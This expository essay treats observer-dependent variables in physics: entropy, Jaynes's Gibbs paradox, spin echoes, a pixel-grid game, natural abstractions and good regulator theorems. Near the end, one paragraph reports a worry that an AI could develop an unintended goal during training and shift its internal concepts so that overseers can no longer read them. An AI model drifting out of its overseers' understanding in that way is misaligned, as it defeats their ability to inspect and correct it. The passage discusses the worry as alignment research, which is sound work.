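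Their account also explains why physicists can use thermodynamics and hydrodynamics for the same gas. Someone who records the pressure in each corner of a room needs hydrodynamic variables, because a sound wave that is in one corner now will soon reach another. Someone who records only the average pressure doesn't need them. The two people have different causal states because they are predicting different things, and neither set of states is more objective.

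### A gas that needs more than a temperature

A few variables are enough to describe argon because collisions scramble almost everything they do not conserve. In 2006 Toshiya Kinoshita, Trevor Wenger and David Weiss of Penn State University made a gas in which collisions scramble much less.

Dumé (2006), in *Putting equilibrium on hold*, describes the experiment. The physicists crossed laser beams to make thousands of parallel tubes of light, each holding about 150 rubidium atoms that could move only along the tube. They used other lasers to set the atoms swinging back and forth with about the same amplitude. After thousands of collisions the atoms were still swinging with the amplitude they had started with. A similarly energetic gas in three dimensions reaches thermal equilibrium after only a few collisions, according to Kinoshita, in *A quantum Newton's cradle*. (A Newton's cradle is the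 desk toy in which a row of hanging steel balls passes a knock from one end to the other.)

A calculation for ordinary colliding balls explains most of the difference. Suppose two balls of equal mass meet on a line with velocities $u$ and $w$ and leave with velocities $u'$ and $w'$. Conservation of momentum and energy requires

$$u' + w' = u + w, \qquad u'^2 + w'^2 = u^2 + w^2 .$$

There are only two solutions. The balls either keep their velocities, as if they had passed through each other, or swap them. Either way, the list of velocities is the same after the collision as before. In three dimensions, the two outgoing velocities take six numbers to specify, and conservation of momentum and energy fixes only four. The other two depend on exactly how the balls hit each other, so repeated collisions soon spread the velocities out.

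An observer who knew only the number of atoms in a tube and their total energy could not predict the distribution of their speeds. One tube might contain atoms that all swing with the same amplitude, while another, with the same total energy, contains some fast atoms and some slow ones. The gases would stay different for as long as the conservation laws held, so her predictions would depend on how each gas had started, as they did for the magnet. *Relaxation in a Completely Integrable Many-Body Quantum System* finds this dependence in simulations, where the gas settles into a steady state that retains more memory of its starting conditions than ordinary thermal equilibrium does.

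Physicists have extended the standard formula for thermal equilibrium to cover such gases. In the extended version, the *generalized Gibbs ensemble*, the statistical state of the gas is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_j \lambda_j \hat I_j\Big).$$

Each $\hat I_j$ is a conserved quantity. The starting conditions fix its multiplier $\lambda_j$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If energy is the only conserved quantity, there is one multiplier, which is equivalent to the temperature. More conserved quantities mean more multipliers, which *Does an isolated quantum system relax?* (2015) calls generalized temperatures. Conservation laws therefore determine how many variables the observer needs, even if the observer wants a shorter description.

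This rule needs qualifying, because an isolated system has far more conserved quantities than anyone uses. For example, yesterday's microstate of an isolated gas is conserved in a sense, because in principle someone could calculate it from the microstate today or on any later day and get the same answer. But it is no use to someone with a pressure gauge. *Generalized Gibbs ensemble in integrable lattice models* (2016) raises the question of which conserved quantities belong in the formula. On Shalizi and Moore's approach, they are the ones that affect the future values of the chosen readings. In *Experimental Observation of a Generalized Gibbs Ensemble* (2014), Langen and colleagues split a one-dimensional rubidium gas into two halves and found that it settled into a state of this generalized kind. About ten modes, or patterns of vibration, were enough to fit the data, although the gas has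 many more conserved quantities, as *Understanding many-body physics in one dimension from the Lieb-Liniger model* (2015) notes.

The conservation laws in these experiments are also only approximate, because the trap that holds the atoms slightly violates these laws. *The Theory of Generalised Hydrodynamics for the One-dimensional Bose Gas* (2023) describes a simulation that included the trap, in which the atoms had still not reached a thermal state after ten swings. Kinoshita did see the gas move towards thermal equilibrium when atoms could tunnel between tubes, because their collisions were then no longer strictly one-dimensional.

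Which variables matter therefore depends on when the observer looks. Leiberton and Rigol (2026), in *Hydrodynamization in 1D Bose gases at nonzero temperature*, calculated what happens just after a laser pulse drives such a gas far from equilibrium. The pulse creates a fine ripple in the density, which oscillates with a period of 65.5 microseconds and gradually fades. Someone taking readings every few microseconds has to know where the ripple is in its cycle. After it fades, they need the distribution of *rapidities*, the momenta of long-lived disturbances in the gas that behave like particles. In a real trap these disturbances don't last forever, so someone who waited much longer between readings should be able to use the usual variables again.

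A quantity can last without being conserved. Shalizi and Moore discuss *spin glasses*, materials whose magnetic atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. The material gets stuck in one of many arrangements, and at low temperatures it can take geological ages to escape. No law conserves the arrangement, but an observer still needs to know the probability of each arrangement the material could reach in the time she has. The number of variables she needs depends on how many relevant quantities outlast her time step, and conserved quantities are the clearest examples.

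### What the observer still chooses

The observer's instruments and interests determine her first set of readings, and Shalizi and Moore conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions". Their procedure accepts any starting partition, but most partitions would probably lead to a single causal state, as the odd-or-even partition does. An observer who picked one at random could therefore probably predict nothing beyond fixed odds. The observer can check whether a variable's present readings help to predict later ones without first deciding which of its effects matter, which helps answer Soto's charge that counting effects is circular.

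She also chooses her time step and, when several completing variables are equivalent, which one to measure. The second choice is mostly a matter of convenience. A physicist with a thermometer and one who counts molecules may write different equations, but each can translate the other's results. The time step matters more, because changing it can change which microstates belong together. A physicist who measured a gas once a year would lose variables that one who measured it every second could use.

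The definition of a causal state doesn't account for computing power. For the computer-generated dice throws, a long enough record gives causal states that distinguish every different future sequence, but an observer who can't do the calculation can't use them. The basic definition also leaves out control. Shalizi's doctoral thesis, *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata*, extends the method to systems that turn inputs into outputs, which is closer to the position of someone who sets the field around a magnet and watches the response.

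Shalizi and Moore admit that they cannot explain why temperature is useful for almost every material despite large differences in microscopic physics, whereas the nematic director, a variable used for liquid crystals, is useless for describing a magnet. An observer could use their procedure to arrive at temperature in argon and then, separately, in iron, but the procedure gives her no reason to expect the same variable both times.

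## Two gases that no one can tell apart

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that entropy depends on the observer more than pressure does, even though a gas can be described by its temperature and entropy instead of its pressure and volume. In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), he described a case in which two experimenters assign different entropies to the same gas without either making a mistake.

Entropy has two standard definitions. Rudolf Clausius, who introduced the idea in the nineteenth century, defined it through heat: a system that slowly absorbs an amount of heat $Q$ at temperature $T$ gains entropy $Q/T$. Ludwig Boltzmann later connected it with microstates. In his formula,

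$$S = k \ln W,$$

$W$ is the number of microstates in the present macrostate, and $k$ is a constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Boltzmann explained this by arguing that macrostates with higher entropy contain vastly more microstates. A millionth of a calorie of heat adds very little entropy at room temperature, but if two macrostates differ by that amount, the larger one has about $e^{10^{15}}$ times as many microstates. A gas moving among its microstates practically never ends up in the smaller one. But $W$ depends on how someone has sorted the microstates into macrostates.

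### Argon before and after Whifnium

Jaynes supposed that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically in every experiment anyone can now perform. They differ only in that A2, unlike A1, dissolves in Whifnium, an element no one has discovered yet. A box has a thin diaphragm across the middle, with half a mole of A1 on the left and half a mole of A2 on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the diaphragm and the gases mix.

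A present-day chemist would record no change. The temperature, pressure and energy stay the same, and she can restore what she regards as the original state by putting the diaphragm back. She assigns the mixing an entropy change of zero, and all her predictions about argon come out right. A chemist of the next century, who has Whifnium, knows that each kind of argon has spread through twice its original volume. For $n$ moles of gas in all, his figure is

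$$\Delta S = nR \ln 2,$$

where $R$ is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. For one mole this comes to 5.76 joules per kelvin (J/K).

Boltzmann's formula gives both answers. For the later chemist, each of the $N$ atoms has twice as much room after the mixing, so $W$ grows by a factor of $2^N$ and the entropy rises by $k \ln 2^N = nR \ln 2$. The earlier chemist starts with a much larger macrostate, because hers includes every way of choosing which half of the atoms are on the left. For her, removing the diaphragm adds only the cases in which the two sides hold unequal numbers of atoms. That raises the entropy by about 4 × 10⁻²² J/K, which is far too little to measure.

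The formula $nR \ln 2$ does not depend on which two gases are mixed. Mixing argon with helium gives 5.76 J/K, and so does mixing two gases as alike as A1 and A2, but mixing a gas with itself gives zero. Physicists call this sudden drop the *Gibbs paradox*, after J. Willard Gibbs, who discussed it in the 1870s. Textbooks usually credit quantum theory with the solution, on the grounds that swapping two identical particles makes no physical difference. Jaynes argued that Gibbs had already solved it by asking what it takes to undo the mixing. With two gases, returning each to its own side requires work. With one gas, putting the diaphragm back is enough, because nobody requires each molecule to return to its original side. The sudden drop comes from a change in what people mean by "restore", not from a change in how the molecules behave.

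### How a new piston extracts the work

If gases mix at constant temperature and entropy rises by $\Delta S$, the mixing could have been used to do up to $T\Delta S$ of work. For a mole of argon at 300 K, the later chemist can obtain up to about 1.73 kilojoules, enough to lift a kilogram by 176 metres.

He places a piston made of Whifnium next to the diaphragm and then removes the diaphragm. A2 passes through the Whifnium until its pressure is the same on both sides, so it does not push the piston either way. A1 can't get through. It pushes on the piston from the left with nothing to balance it, and the piston moves right until A1 fills the box. If the piston moves slowly, and heat flows in from the surroundings to keep the temperature constant, the work is

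$$W_1 = n_1 RT \ln\frac{V}{V_1} = 0.5 \times 8.314 \times 300 \times \ln 2 \approx 864 \text{ joules},$$

where $n_1$ is the amount of A1, $V_1$ its original volume and $V$ the volume of the whole box. A2 has spread out without doing any work, so half of the opportunity is gone. To avoid this, the chemist adds a second piston of "Whafnium", which lets A1 through and stops A2. It moves left and provides the other 864 joules.

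Suppose the earlier chemist watches the version with two pistons and doesn't know what they are made of. By all her measurements, the argon finishes exactly as it started, yet 1.73 kilojoules of heat have left the surroundings and turned entirely into work. The entropy of the surroundings has fallen by 5.76 J/K and she can find no increase to offset it, so to her this violates the second law. The later chemist sees no violation, because on his account the argon's entropy rose by the same 5.76 J/K. He can also reverse the process by pushing the pistons back to their starting positions, which takes 1.73 kilojoules of work, unmixes the argon and returns the heat to the surroundings.

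A third chemist could play the same trick on him if A2 itself came in two kinds and she had a substance that separated them. Jaynes thought this series could continue indefinitely, so he qualified the second law. In his version, no one can reproducibly lower entropy by manipulating only the variables that define their macrostates. If someone seems to have done it, they should look for a variable they have left out.

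Evidence could still refute the second law, because anyone who explains an apparent violation by a missing variable has to say how much work that variable makes available. Here it is at most 1.73 kilojoules. Once the argon has mixed, the pistons deliver no more work until someone does work to separate it again. A machine that kept turning heat into work without such a limit would violate the law, and a hidden kind of argon could not explain the violation.

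The chemists can therefore agree on the position and velocity of every atom and still assign different entropies, because they place that microstate in different macrostates. Their choice of macrostate doesn't affect the total energy, which is the sum of the energies of the atoms. Jaynes concluded that energy is a physical property of the microstate and entropy is not.

### Where pressure belongs

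Pressure, like energy, seems not to depend on the observer. The microstate determines it, and both chemists read the same value on the same gauge before and after the mixing.

The total pressure has the same value before and after the discovery of Whifnium, but the discovery changes whether it is enough to predict what the argon will do. For the earlier chemist, total pressure, volume and temperature are a complete description of the argon, and her causal states depend on nothing else. The later chemist also needs the partial pressures to predict what his pistons will do. If the gauge reads one atmosphere throughout, A1 contributes all of the pressure on the left before the mixing and half of it afterwards. These partial pressures were properties of the microstate long before anyone could measure them.

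Energy and pressure are still not absolute in every sense. A box's kinetic energy depends on its velocity relative to the observer. *Putting Pressure Under Pressure* (2026) argues that the classical concept of pressure seems to break down altogether when a system moves very fast relative to the observer. The two chemists are at rest beside the same box, so relative motion doesn't explain their disagreement about entropy.

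### Knowledge or equipment

Jaynes called entropy "anthropomorphic" and described it as a kind of human information. He had already given two readings of $W$ in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965). In the reading he called subjective, $W$ measures an experimenter's ignorance of the microstate. In the objective reading, it measures how little control she has over the microstate when she can adjust only the usual large-scale variables. He thought the objective reading was perhaps more pertinent.

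In the Whifnium story, the readings change together because the discovery brings both knowledge and a piston, but one can change without the other. A chemist who had proof that there are two kinds of argon, but no Whifnium or anything like it, could not get any work out of mixing them. A chemist who believed all argon was the same, but happened to make a piston from Whifnium, would still find that it moved and could lift a weight. Jaynes compares knowledge of microstates to knowledge of fish, since the number of fish a person catches is an objective fact that depends on what they know. The catch does depend on that knowledge, but only because it affects where the person puts the net.

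Entropy is then means-relative: it depends on what an agent can do to the system. Myrvold reads Maxwell this way. Robertson and Prunkl quote Maxwell's description of dissipated energy as energy that people "cannot lay hold of and direct at pleasure". A being who could direct every molecule would not notice energy becoming unavailable, and neither would one who could direct no energy at all, so energy appears to dissipate only to beings in between. In the same passage, though, Maxwell also described confusion as relative to the mind that perceives it.

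### Spins that fall back into step

Whifnium is imaginary, but in 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn found a real case in which order returned to a system that seemed to have lost it. Balian's *Information in statistical physics* explains the experiment, called a *spin echo*, step by step.

Many atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets, and physicists call their directions *spins*. In a magnetic field, each spin turns steadily around the direction of the field, like the axis of a tilted spinning top. The instruments measure only the sample's total magnetisation, which is large when the spins point the same way and zero when they point in all directions.

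The experimenter starts by applying a short magnetic pulse that leaves all the spins pointing the same way, at right angles to the field. The field is slightly stronger in some parts of the liquid than in others, so some spins turn faster. They drift out of step until the total magnetisation is zero, and the sample then looks like one in thermal equilibrium at a high temperature. After a time $\tau$ the experimenter applies a second pulse, which gives every spin half a turn about the direction in which they all started. A spin that was ahead by some angle is now behind by the same angle. It still turns faster than the average, so it catches up after another interval $\tau$, just as the slow spins fall back into line. With $\tau$ equal to 5 milliseconds, three spins might do this:

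| Speed relative to the average | Angle after 5 ms | Angle just after the pulse | Angle after 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° per ms faster | +150° | −150° | 0° |
| Average | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 20° per ms slower | −100° | +100° | 0° |

For an observer whose macrostates depend only on total magnetisation, the entropy rises from zero to its maximum and then falls back to zero. If each nucleus has two possible orientations, as in hydrogen, the maximum for a mole of nuclei is $R \ln 2$, the same 5.76 J/K as for the argon.

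Physicists at first found the echo slightly miraculous because it seemed to violate thermodynamics. Balian compares the experimenter to a conjurer who shuffles a pack of cards in a way that secretly preserves its order. One reply is that the spins' order was not very well hidden, since at time $\tau$ each spin's direction still matched the strength of the field at its location. Collisions in a gas, by contrast, spread the order among so many molecules that no one could hope to recover it.

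Later experiments on solids make that reply less convincing. In a solid, neighbouring spins flip each other, much as molecules exchange momentum when they collide, and the order spreads into correlations among more and more spins. Experimenters found a sequence of pulses and radio waves, known as a "magic sandwich", that makes these interactions run backwards. In one version they run backwards at half speed, so restoring the order takes twice as long as losing it did. The magnetisation then returns, although most other instruments would have detected no order in the sample before the sequence began.

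Balian concludes that irreversibility is relative and that entropy has a subjective aspect at the microscopic level. The experiments support the first claim well but give little support to the second. The pulse acts on every spin in the same way, and the experimenter needn't know where any of them points. A pulse triggered by accident at the right moment would produce the same echo. Physical processes that the pulse does not reverse also limit how often this works, because they gradually destroy the order and make each echo weaker than the last.

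Whether entropy fell during the echo depends on the choice of macrostates. By Jaynes's rule, an experimenter who intends to use the second pulse should define her macrostates by magnetisation plus either the match between each spin and its local field or a record of when the first pulse occurred. Balian also calculates the entropy of the full quantum state, which stays at zero throughout.

### Ice, milk and a heater

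Ice melts in a warm drink whatever anyone knows about its molecules. The philosopher David Albert has made the same point by asking why our ignorance should make milk dissolve in coffee. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) argues that heat flowed from hot to cold long before there were people, and does so in distant stars. If entropy is to explain that flow, it can't measure what people believe.

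They add an example in which calculating entropy from belief gives the wrong number. An isolated room contains a 500-watt battery-powered heater, and an observer outside doesn't know whether it is on. If the heater runs for ten minutes, it releases 300 kilojoules and raises the room's entropy by roughly 1,000 J/K. If it is off, the entropy doesn't change. The observer, who considers the two cases equally likely, calculates entropy from her own probabilities and gets an increase of about 500 J/K, which is wrong in both cases.

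This is a good argument against identifying thermodynamic entropy with the spread of someone's beliefs. Goldstein and colleagues direct it at Jaynes's 1965 paper, among others. It is much weaker against his later account, where entropy is a function of measurable variables such as temperature. Anyone with a thermometer could tell whether the room was warm. The work someone could get from the room also depends on whether the battery is still full, not on the observer's 50% guess. An entropy defined relative to equipment therefore takes one of the two correct values.

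The argument about ice and milk has a similar answer. In Jaynes's example, the atoms may follow exactly the same paths whichever chemist is watching, so neither chemist's description makes the gases mix. The descriptions differ on how much work the mixing wastes. Heat also doesn't need an observer to choose the relevant variables, because, as Rovelli argued, the way two bodies interact determines them.

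Goldstein and colleagues prefer Boltzmann's entropy, which groups microstates into macrostates when they look the same on a large scale. They grant that "look the same" leaves some choice, and that the choice reflects human interests, but they regard the resulting entropy as an objective answer to a question that people happen to find interesting. They also think the choice matters less as the number of particles grows. This is true of precision, since measuring the same variables more finely hardly changes the entropy of a large system, but not of which variables to include. Deciding whether A1 and A2 look the same changes the entropy of the unmixed argon by $k \ln 2$ per atom, so the disagreement grows in proportion to the amount of gas. On this point they seem closer to Jaynes than one would expect from their criticism of him.

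### Relative to resources

Robertson and Prunkl hold that thermodynamics depends on resources, not minds. They group Myrvold's view with two others that start from a fixed list of operations. One treats thermodynamics as a branch of control theory, the engineering study of how to steer a system from one state to another. The other, *resource theory*, specifies which quantum states are freely available and which operations are allowed. Any state that no one can make from the available states using those operations counts as a resource. For some natural lists of operations, physicists have derived a quantum version of the second law.

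They compare the dependence on resources to the way time depends on the frame of reference in special relativity. Once someone specifies the equipment, both chemists can agree that mixing the argon leaves its entropy unchanged relative to ordinary pistons but changes it by 5.76 J/K relative to the new ones. Robertson and Prunkl would call such a quantity less fundamental, but no less objective. Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2026), in *Coarse-Grained Quantum Thermodynamics*, take the related position that when instruments have limited precision, the quantities depend on the observation but the laws do not.

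The comparison with relativity is imperfect. Someone who knows the relative velocity of two frames can convert between them in either direction, but only the later chemist can work out the other's answer, by ignoring the difference between A1 and A2. The earlier chemist can't work out his, because her measurements are consistent with one kind of argon, or two, or fifty. Neither figure is mistaken, but the later chemist knows more about the gas.

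Maxwell imagined an extreme case of such an advantage. His *demon* guards a tiny door between two chambers of gas and lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so that one chamber heats up and the other cools without any work. Maxwell thought people couldn't do the same only because they lacked the skill. If he was right, the second law would hold only until people had the technology to do it.

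Robertson and Prunkl doubt this, because people can now manipulate single molecules, yet engines are still subject to the same maximum efficiency. The usual explanation is *Landauer's principle*, that resetting one bit of memory raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least $k \ln 2$. A demon that unmixed a mole of argon by recording the kind of each atom would eventually have to clear about 6 × 10²³ bits. That would raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least $R \ln 2$, or 5.76 J/K, which is exactly how much the sorting lowered the entropy of the gas.

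Some philosophers of physics, including John Norton, reject the principle, and Robertson and Prunkl concede that several of its proofs are too narrow. They add that nobody expects a demon to solve the energy crisis. This is evidence of physicists' confidence, but it doesn't prove that a demon is impossible. If such a limit does hold, it holds for every possible set of equipment, so that part of thermodynamics is not means-relative. *Are Entropy Bounds Epistemic?* (Adlam 2023) considers a similar argument about gravity. Even if the entropy of a region of space is relative to each observer, a maximum that applies to all possible observers may reflect how many independent ways the region itself can vary.

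Part of Robertson and Prunkl's defence rests on quantum probabilities, which most physicists regard as objective. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, think that defences of this sort don't address why thermodynamics seems subjective. In their view, it seems so because its concepts describe relations, and making the probabilities objective would not change that. They illustrate this with *passivity*. A system is in a passive state if no one can extract work by driving it through a cycle, even with complete control over the driving. *Thermodynamics as a Consequence of Information Conservation* describes a stronger condition, complete passivity, in which a state has the lowest energy possible for its entropy. Such a state has the standard form for thermal equilibrium, including a temperature.

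*The second law and beyond in microscopic quantum setups* (2018) stresses that passivity depends on both the state and the energy function. Suppose 70% of a set of spins point along a magnetic field, which is the low-energy direction, and 30% point against it. Flipping them all would take work, so the state is passive. If the field pointed the other way, 70% of the same spins would be in the high-energy direction, and flipping them all would release energy. The directions of the spins are the same in both cases, and whether the state is passive doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

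Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier separate relational concepts from epistemic ones, which concern knowledge, and from means-relative ones. In the Whifnium case, whether a chemist believes in two kinds of argon is epistemic, and whether she owns the right piston is a matter of means. But A2 dissolves in Whifnium and A1 does not, and this relation between the substances held before anyone discovered it. On a lifeless planet, a loose plug of Whifnium between a pocket of A1 and a pocket of A2 would move, and a calculation that treated all argon alike would fail to predict it. The earlier chemist's zero is correct for her laboratory, where nothing responds to the difference, but it would be wrong on that planet.

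An observer's goals can influence which macrostates he chooses, but not the entropy that follows from that choice. A chemist who owns both pistons but has no use for 1.73 kilojoules of work still gets 5.76 J/K if he tracks the two kinds of gas separately. If he decides the distinction isn't worth the trouble and goes back to the old variables, he gets zero again, and that answer works as long as nobody uses the pistons.

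## A 36-pixel game with two scoring rules

The two chemists had different equipment, and the observer who cared about one molecule was watching a gas too chaotic for anyone to predict beyond some limit. Isolating the effect of goals requires observers who are alike in every other way. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood (2024) invented a game with two such observers. The board is a six-by-six grid of 36 pixels, each black or white. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under the cursor. After a million time steps, the player receives a score and the board resets to a random pattern.

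Players A and B have the same view, moves and limit on program length. A earns a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. B earns a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner four-by-four square. The length limit matters because a player with plenty of memory could get a perfect score by storing a separate instruction for each pixel, without grouping them. Harwood expects A's short program to use "top half" and "bottom half", and B's to use "rim" and "inner square". He concludes that two systems need similar goals to arrive at similar abstractions. He did not train any players, but the game is simple enough that his prediction seems safe.

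Counting the pixels shows how little the two groupings have in common:

| | Inner square | Rim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Bottom half | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Whole board | 16 | 20 | 36 |

Eight of the 18 top pixels are in the inner square, the same proportion as 16 of all 36. Learning that a randomly chosen pixel is in the top half therefore doesn't change the odds that it is an inner one, so the mutual information between the groupings is zero. B's grouping doesn't help a player under A's rule. If the player gives the inner square one colour and the rim one colour, 8 of the 16 inner pixels and 10 of the 20 rim pixels will be right for A, whichever colours the player picks. The score is always 18, the average for a random board.

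### When the rule comes late

Harwood's players know their rule from the start. In his exchange with Soto, Wentworth described a board game in which the players learn how to win only late in the game. Until then, they would still benefit from gathering information and resources and building tools with many uses. He used this game as a model of the goals that reward general intelligence. Neither he nor Harwood worked out how learning the rule late would change the pixel game, but this is easy to do, and the result does not quite support the natural abstraction hypothesis.

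Suppose a player labels every pixel, then hears the rule, and must choose each pixel's colour from its label alone. If the rule could be A's or B's, the player needs four labels, one for each block in the table, because any two blocks have different target colours under at least one of the rules. If the target could be any of the 2³⁶ possible patterns, about 69 billion, the player needs 36 labels, because for any two pixels some pattern makes one black and the other white. Six rules are enough to require 36 labels. If the pixels are numbered from 0 to 35 in six-digit binary, the first rule's target could be black wherever the first digit is 1, the second rule's wherever the second digit is 1, and so on. Any two pixels differ in at least one digit, so no two can share a label.

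General goals alone therefore encourage a player to keep every detail. The player has reason to use a coarse summary only if the detail is useless or burdensome.

The board's dynamics could do this. Suppose the pixels in each half changed places at random before anyone announced the rule. To predict the later board, a player would then need only the number of black pixels in each half, whatever its scoring rule, much as observers of argon can rely on its total energy. These two counts take about 6.3 bits to specify, while the full pattern takes 36. Camera noise could have a similar effect. If every picture showed each half's black pixels scattered at random within that half, a player could learn only the counts, however many pictures it took.

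A penalty for using memory makes each player's summary coarser without making the summaries alike, whereas the shuffling gives both players the same reason to discard the same details. Suppose a player expects A's rule nine times out of ten and B's otherwise. Before the penalty, it scores 36 with four labels and averages 34.2 with only "top" and "bottom", so it should drop the distinction between "rim" and "inner square" if the penalty for the extra memory is more than 1.8 points. A player with the opposite expectations would keep that distinction and drop the one between "top" and "bottom".

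### General goals, new instruments and honeybees

In the comments on Harwood's post, Wentworth agreed that observers with different goals should converge if his hypothesis is right, and said that if they didn't, that would be one of the clearest ways to falsify it. But he limited the claim to goals that reward fairly general abilities, and to systems that have acquired those abilities. Neither A nor B qualifies, since each has one fixed task. He thinks a general and capable agent must be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment, even if it learns some only when it needs them. Narrower agents use only some of them, and those with similar senses or goals use more of the same ones.

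Wentworth also expects natural abstractions to form a discrete set, so agents may use different ones but won't use a continuous range of slight variants. The pixel board has no such set. Moving one pixel from "top" to "bottom" gives a grouping that suits a slightly different scoring rule as well as the original grouping suits the original rule. If natural abstractions are discrete, it must be because the world has features that the board lacks, such as the conservation laws that separate energy from most other functions of a gas's microstate.

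He thinks an agent could reason in other ways, such as by simulating everything at the quantum level or learning from enormous amounts of data, but both would take extreme resources. In his view, correct reasoning that uses few resources relies on natural abstractions. His hypothesis is therefore about observers with limited computing power and data, and an observer without those limits might not need abstractions at all.

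Harwood reports a compromise from Alex Altair, one of the people whose discussions led to the post. Altair suggested that small changes in a goal might change an agent's abstractions only slightly, and that large changes in abstractions might require exponentially different goals. The pixel game fits the first part, since changing the target colour of one pixel adds a single exception to the program. It fits the second part less well, because A's and B's rules disagree about 18 of the 36 pixels, yet each takes only a sentence to state and neither goal is contrived.

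Wentworth thinks that differences in senses delay convergence but don't prevent it. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human abilities grew. As Soto put it, an observer can use the partitions its senses allow to build tools such as a thermal camera and to form correct hypotheses about other partitions, as long as something simple like the laws of physics connects them all. Two observers who keep extending their senses might end up tracking similar partitions, and their original senses and goals would matter less and less. Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments. Wentworth's argument is more convincing for senses than for goals, because A and B can already see every pixel and still have no reason to group them alike.

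Harwood's example from nature is honeybees. A bee that has found flowers dances to show other bees where they are, and people had no concept of this dance until they studied bees. A defender of the hypothesis might reply that people can learn the concept, which would count as convergence. Harwood answers that people learn it only if they set out to understand bees, and that even then it took years. One commenter objected that people already had the concepts they needed, such as location, food and communication. Another imagined A and B playing on the same board, where each would have to learn the other's grouping to predict its moves. That commenter granted that this makes the bees' concepts natural only in a trivial way, for someone trying to understand bees. They also thought that any culture would develop the concept of distance but not the metre, and that the distance at which bees switch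 to a different dance may matter only to bees.

Much of this dispute is about what "converge" means. Harwood makes a good case that observers with different goals can use different abstractions by default. He doesn't show that they couldn't learn each other's, and Wentworth's claim about general intelligence relies mostly on that ability.

The distinction matters for a worry Soto raised about AI. Wentworth hoped to use natural abstractions to find the concepts inside an AI and direct it toward a chosen goal. Soto asked what would happen if the AI developed a goal about "molecular squiggles" during training and its concepts changed to suit that goal, so that its overseers could no longer read them. Regular checks during training might catch the change, unless concepts depend on goals so strongly that catching it would take a trillion checks, which Soto thought unlikely. Wentworth replied that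 he could probably understand molecular squiggles if he paid attention to them, and that a generally intelligent AI would probably still track the most widely relevant abstractions, including general facts about people. These are expectations rather than results, and experiments on the concepts that trained systems learn can test them more directly.

### What the theorems prove

Harwood suggested looking for a theorem that any agent which succeeds at its goals must use certain abstractions. Existing results go part of the way. The oldest is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which claims that the simplest and most successful regulator of a system must be a model of it. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to control the outcome, like a ship's autopilot. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that the proof shows only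 that an optimal regulator with no needless randomness always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. By that standard, a device that just copies its input would count as a model, and so would one that does the same thing in every state.

Wentworth's replacement, known as the "gooder regulator" theorem, has the same structure as the game with a late rule. A regulator receives data $X$ about a system $S$ and stores a summary $M$. Later it receives further information $Y$, which determines the game it has to play, and it acts on $M$ and $Y$ together. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays optimally and that $M$ holds as little information as optimal play allows. He also assumes a rich set of games: whenever two values of $X$ imply different probabilities for $S$, at least one game calls for different play. It follows that

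$$M(x) = M(x') \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \Pr(S \mid x) = \Pr(S \mid x').$$

If two values of the data imply the same probabilities for $S$, then in any given game the same play is best for both, and storing the difference would waste memory. If they imply different probabilities, a regulator that treated them alike would play at least one game badly. So $M$ must contain exactly what the data reveal about $S$. Shalizi and Moore group histories into causal states in a similar way, but they assumed an observer who wants to predict, whereas the regulator here needs predictions to do well at many games.

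The theorem doesn't guarantee that $M$ is a coarse summary. If $S$ is the position of a pixel and the rule could be any of the six binary ones, $M$ has to identify every pixel. If $S$ is the pattern after the random shuffling, and the games are varied enough, $M$ contains only the two counts. The coarseness comes from the shuffling, and whoever applies the theorem has to choose $S$. The theorem also doesn't specify how the regulator encodes $M$, so two optimal regulators could store the same information in very different forms.

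Other versions of the theorem show less about what is inside the agent. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that its result, like the simpler versions before it, describes an agent's behaviour but not its structure. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having a model. This is closer to Soto's view of agency, because the observer supplies the interpretation.

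Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do not assume that the agent is optimal or short of memory. Their agent takes instructions made up of a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities don't change. The agent can see which state it is in. For every instruction with up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. A *world model* here is a table that gives, for each state $s$ and action $a$, the probability $P$ of moving to each possible next state. They prove that someone who knows only how the agent responds to instructions can work out an estimate $\hat P$ of each probability with an error of at most

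$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose the pixel game's flip button works only 80% of the time. Someone tells the player to try the same flip 100 times, resetting the board before each attempt, and to commit on its first move to getting either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. A good player chooses "more than" when $k$ is 50 and "at most" when $k$ is 95. It switches near 80, so an observer can estimate the flip's success probability from the player's choices alone. For sequences of up to 101 sub-goals and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.06.

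The proof only requires an agent to be good at a small set of such bets, not at every possible goal. But a player who only faces A's rule never has to make these bets, so the theorem doesn't apply to that player. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals concerning only the next state without its choices revealing any of these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

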